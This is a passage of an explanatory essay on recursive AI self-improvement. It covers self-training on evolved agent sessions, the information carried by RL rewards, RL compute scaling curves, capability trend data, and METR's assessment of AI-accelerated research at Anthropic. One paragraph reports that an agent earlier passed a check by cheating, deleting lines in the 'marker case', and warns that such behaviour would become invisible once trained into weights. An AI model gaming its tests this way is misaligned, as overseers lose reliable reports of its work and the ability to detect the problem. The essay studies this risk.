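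Developers could raise the limit on what the model can do by training it on the improved agent's successful work. This would be filtered self-training with a better way of producing samples. At the success rates in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, one attempt at each of 1,000 similar issues would give about 500 successful sessions with the improved agent, compared with 200 with the original. The extra sessions would include solutions to problems that the model rarely solved with its original tools. After training, the model might propose edits to the agent's code that it could not have proposed before.

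Zhang and colleagues leave this for future work, including whether an agent could rewrite the code that trains its model. *SIA* (2026) goes further by combining scaffold edits with reinforcement learning on the weights. The Code World Model also learned from successful agent sessions, but those sessions came from reinforcement learning, not an edited scaffold.

Training the model would raise the limit on improvement but not remove it, because the next search would again depend on what the new model can propose. The gains from training and from better scaffolds might also overlap. If the model learns to check its work and make small edits without special tools, a scaffold that enforces those habits will add less. Zhang and colleagues note that recent models have already allowed developers to simplify scaffolds for current coding benchmarks.

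Researchers could test whether training on the evolved agent's sessions helps by training a model on them, returning it to the original two-tool scaffold, and running a second search with the same budget. If the second search produced an agent that scored higher on new tasks than the first search's agent, the training would have improved the best result the search could reach. A third and fourth cycle would show whether the gains continue.

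The next model would also learn from sessions that scored well by cheating. In the marker case, the researchers could find the trick by reading which lines the agent had deleted. After training, a similar behavior would be spread across billions of weights, so nobody could find it by reading code changes.

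## What each signal costs and how fast capability can grow

Every round of self-improvement costs computing time, and the return depends partly on how much information each attempt provides. If a model succeeds on a fraction $p$ of its attempts, a pass-or-fail result provides on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The average is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. At 1%, a success is worth 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure is almost no surprise. The limit is the same for a ten-token answer and a million-token agent session.

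Next-token prediction provides a target at every token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.01, seeing that token provides 6.6 bits. A model that has to guess the token and learns only whether it was right gets an average of 0.08 bits per guess. This gap depends on how many answers are possible. If there are only two, learning that one is wrong reveals the other, so the two signals are equally informative.

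In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information large models get from pretraining and from RL. He estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token for most of its length. Attempts at hard reasoning problems run to over 10,000 tokens, so RL provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that an attempt may need a million tokens. He concludes that RL provides between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

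### Why a few bits can be enough

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows why bits are a poor measure of a training signal's usefulness. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, with 5.3 million training attempts that provided at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct. At 3 bits per token, pretraining provides that many bits in 1.8 million tokens, about the length of fifteen novels, but training on that much text would be very unlikely to produce a similar gain.

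Ord likewise notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of the information in pretraining has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. A blog post replying to him, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), uses this to explain why RL works. It argues that for someone who cares about one task, most of the pretraining signal is noise because it concerns details that don't affect success, while the very little information in a reward is all about success. The post is explicitly speculative and doesn't measure either signal.

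Fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts gives the model a target at every token, yet it often works less well than RL. Part of the reason is that unfiltered samples give the model no new information, so the only new information is which attempts passed. Filtered self-training therefore gets no more information than RL from the same attempts, and it discards the failures.

| Training signal | New information | Main cost |
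|---|---|---|
| Existing text | About 3 bits per token | Finding more good text |
| Unchecked output | None | Generating the text |
| Pass or fail | At most 1 bit per attempt | Generating a whole attempt and running the tests |
| Error messages and traces | Up to several bits per token of computer output | The same, plus training the model to use them |

Execution feedback can provide more than one bit per attempt, but much of a program's output may be predictable or irrelevant to the task.

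A shortage of bits still limits what RL can teach. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that RL can make a small, precise change to a strong model but can't teach a language from scratch. This would explain why developers train on examples of agent work before RL. Those examples raise the success rate, so more attempts are informative, and they leave less for RL to teach. The failed early starts in the parity task fit this account.

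### What more RL compute buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how RL gains grow with compute. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI processor running for an hour. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 of these problems out of training and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 steps. The average pass rate $R_C$ after compute $C$ followed an S-shaped curve:

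$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. The model has made half its total gain when compute reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, suppose a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 61%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 4,000 GPU-hours and $B$ is 2. It reaches 45.5% after 4,000 hours, 54.8% after 8,000, 59.2% after 16,000 and 60.5% after 32,000. The first doubling of compute adds 9.3 points and the last adds 1.3.

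The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Their recipe, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 61%, higher than that of any other recipe they compared. They estimated from repeated runs that the ceiling was uncertain by about 2 percentage points.

Several choices raised the ceiling:

- Calculating the model's final token scores with greater numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison.
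- Two newer loss functions had much higher ceilings than a widely used one.
- Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a better final result.
- Larger batches also started more slowly and ended higher.
- A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

Most other choices mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who tested only short runs could choose the wrong method. The effects also overlapped. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling barely changed.

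The ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. These experiments used extra compute to make more passes over the same problems, so the curve doesn't show what would happen with a steady supply of new, harder ones, which self-play is meant to provide. Since no pass rate can exceed 100%, the S-shape alone is weak evidence about the limits of RL. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar curves and found that how reliable the curves were depended on the training problems and the subject of the test.

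Expanding RL has also taken relatively little compute because RL started small. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Ten times as much RL would have raised total training compute by about a third. Another tenfold increase would more than triple that new total.

Using OpenAI's published results, Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL training needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more compute per answer. He expects the rapid gains from RL to end, after which progress would depend on longer and more expensive answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how RL scales. Both points seem fair, but although developers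 can often reproduce last year's performance cheaply, reaching a new level for the first time can still be expensive.

### Checkable tasks, slow feedback and transfer

Extra RL compute is useful only if developers have tasks to use it on. A good task needs software the model can act in, a check that is hard to pass without solving the task, and a success rate that isn't close to 0% or 100%. Many of the Code World Model's training issues and SWE-growth's planted bugs had success rates too close to one of those extremes. Better checks often take human work, as HARDTESTGEN's did.

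A second problem with longer tasks is that feedback takes longer to arrive. If an AI agent manages a month-long project and learns only whether it succeeded, it gets at most one bit of feedback a month. Developers could run a thousand copies at once to collect a thousand results, but standard RL needs fresh attempts from the current model, so they could update it on new results only about twelve times a year. They could grade the work along the way, but someone would have to know which early decisions were good, and in business or research this may become clear only at the end.

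These shortages would matter less if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work, but Ord expects RL to produce deep, narrow abilities. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody selected, so a model that improves tends to improve at all of them, whereas RL trains a model only on the tasks developers choose.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether training on mathematics improves other skills. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not improve its performance on every other task.

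Their explanation is that RL makes some strategies more common, which helps on other tasks that suit those strategies and hurts on tasks that need different ones. On one programming problem, the original Qwen model used three approaches in 16 attempts, while the RL-trained model used binary search every time. Across 240 questions from six benchmarks, the average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

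Narrow training with the next-token loss didn't transfer well either. Fine-tuning on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions made Gemma worse on every other kind of task, and Qwen worse on most. So pretraining's breadth probably comes more from the variety of its text than from its loss. RL on equally varied tasks might also produce broad gains, but somebody would have to build a check for each kind of task.

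### Measured growth since 2024

If RL removed an important limit on capability, overall progress should have sped up when developers adopted it. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark scores into a single capabilities index. It estimates that the best score on this index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. In another summary, Epoch AI estimates that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

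OpenAI released the first reasoning models trained with large-scale RL, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. That was five months after the estimated acceleration, so timing alone doesn't show that RL caused it. But the acceleration's date is uncertain because it comes from fitting trends to scattered scores. On a different measure, METR's time horizon, Epoch AI finds a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024, just after the release.

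Comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning models is more informative. According to Epoch AI, the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 for the leading reasoning models and by 6 for non-reasoning models. But reasoning models also use more compute per answer, and developers may have put most of their effort into them. RL is probably an important cause of the faster progress, but these figures don't isolate its effect.

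In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data kept out of the fit. Three of the measures showed acceleration, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best. This suggests that progress sped up once and then continued at a steady pace. If each model were speeding up work on the next, the trend should keep curving upwards.

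A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The nonprofit METR (2026) originally found that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Its January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, used more long tasks and gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

METR warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. According to Globaia, a website that charts METR's results, METR considers horizons above 16 hours less reliable, and the newest models have reached that range. Both the index and the time horizon rely mainly on tasks with clear right answers, the kind RL can train directly, so they may overstate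 progress on other work.

### AI-assisted research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

They found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively puts AI's share at about 80% now, but thinks other causes mattered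 more in late 2025.

According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. The estimate also depends on models that the public can't test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter article that accepts METR's conclusion, says that the public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

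Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

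Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the newsletter article. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

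The companies' own measures of AI-led research support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an automated "research intern" that completes well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities.

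Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but people are poor judges of how much AI raises their productivity. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and cited its own past research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

People still direct this work, so the model isn't improving itself alone, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. The doubled pace does show that AI can speed up the search for better training methods, with experiments to check the results. But the loop combines pretraining, RL, better tools and human judgment, so we can't tell from the pace which training signal matters most.

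Safety decisions also affect the pace. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its RL training, and Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier RL environments for several weeks. A trend measured over such a period reflects both these choices and technical limits.

### If unchecked self-training were enough

How fast capability can grow depends on the slowest part of the improvement loop. Suppose a model could keep improving by training on its own unchecked output. Each round would need only the compute to generate text and train on it. If the first round took ten days and each new model halved the time, ten rounds would take just under 20 days, and so would a hundred. Hardware limits would end the halving early, but progress would still depend only on computing power. Progress would also be as fast in law or management as in programming, since no subject would need a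 verifier.

The experiments so far give little reason to expect a model to keep improving without outside information. Apple's method improved models for one round, and longer loops without such information levelled off or collapsed. If a model did improve steadily over many rounds of this kind, on tests that played no part in its training, forecasters would need to predict much faster AI progress.

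### If verifiers set the pace

Suppose instead that a model improves only through checked attempts. Tasks stop being useful once it learns to solve them. If each round uses up 5,000 tasks and developers can produce 1,000 useful ones a week, a round takes at least five weeks, no matter how fast the model is.

Self-play would relax this limit, since a faster model can also create tasks faster. Progress would then depend heavily on the share of tasks that are useful, which could fall from round to round if the problems became repetitive. Models would improve faster in mathematics and programming than in subjects with slow or disputed results, where progress would depend on transfer from other subjects. Growth in a subject could also jump when someone found an easy, reliable way to check work in it.

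### If experiments set the pace

AI research has a good verifier, because developers can train a model with a new method and measure the result. But that check can take weeks and thousands of processors. Suppose a round takes ten days of work that AI can speed up and ten days of experiments that it can't. If each new model halves the first part, successive rounds take 20, 15, 12.5 and 11.25 days, approaching ten. The pace roughly doubles and then stops rising unless developers add compute or find smaller experiments that predict the results of large ones. Khatri and colleagues' scaling curves help with such predictions by letting developers compare RL methods without running each one to its limit.

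Researchers disagree about how strict this limit is. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own view, points out that if coding can't replace other work, faster coding soon stops helping. If half of researchers' time goes to other work, even instant coding could at most double their output.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, uses a more flexible model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats labour and experiments as partly interchangeable, so faster researchers can get more from the same compute. She works backwards from the doubled pace:

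1. Capability grows through both better methods and more training compute. If each used to contribute half of the growth and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times.
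3. Easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, so the figure today should be somewhat higher, perhaps ten times.

Ten is close to the 12 that staff reported, but both numbers are rough, and the match could be a coincidence. In the same model, with experiments fixed, a hundredfold increase in research labour makes the search for better methods only ten times faster. Cotra nevertheless thinks the process could compound very quickly, because AI labour can grow much faster than a human workforce. She writes that simply extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year.

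METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to the newsletter article, so outsiders can't tell how much more acceleration is possible. A company could test Kwa's strict limit against Cotra's model by holding its experiment compute steady while its models take on more research. If Kwa's limit applies, the pace of progress should soon level off. Under Cotra's model, it should keep rising, though more slowly than the amount of AI labour.
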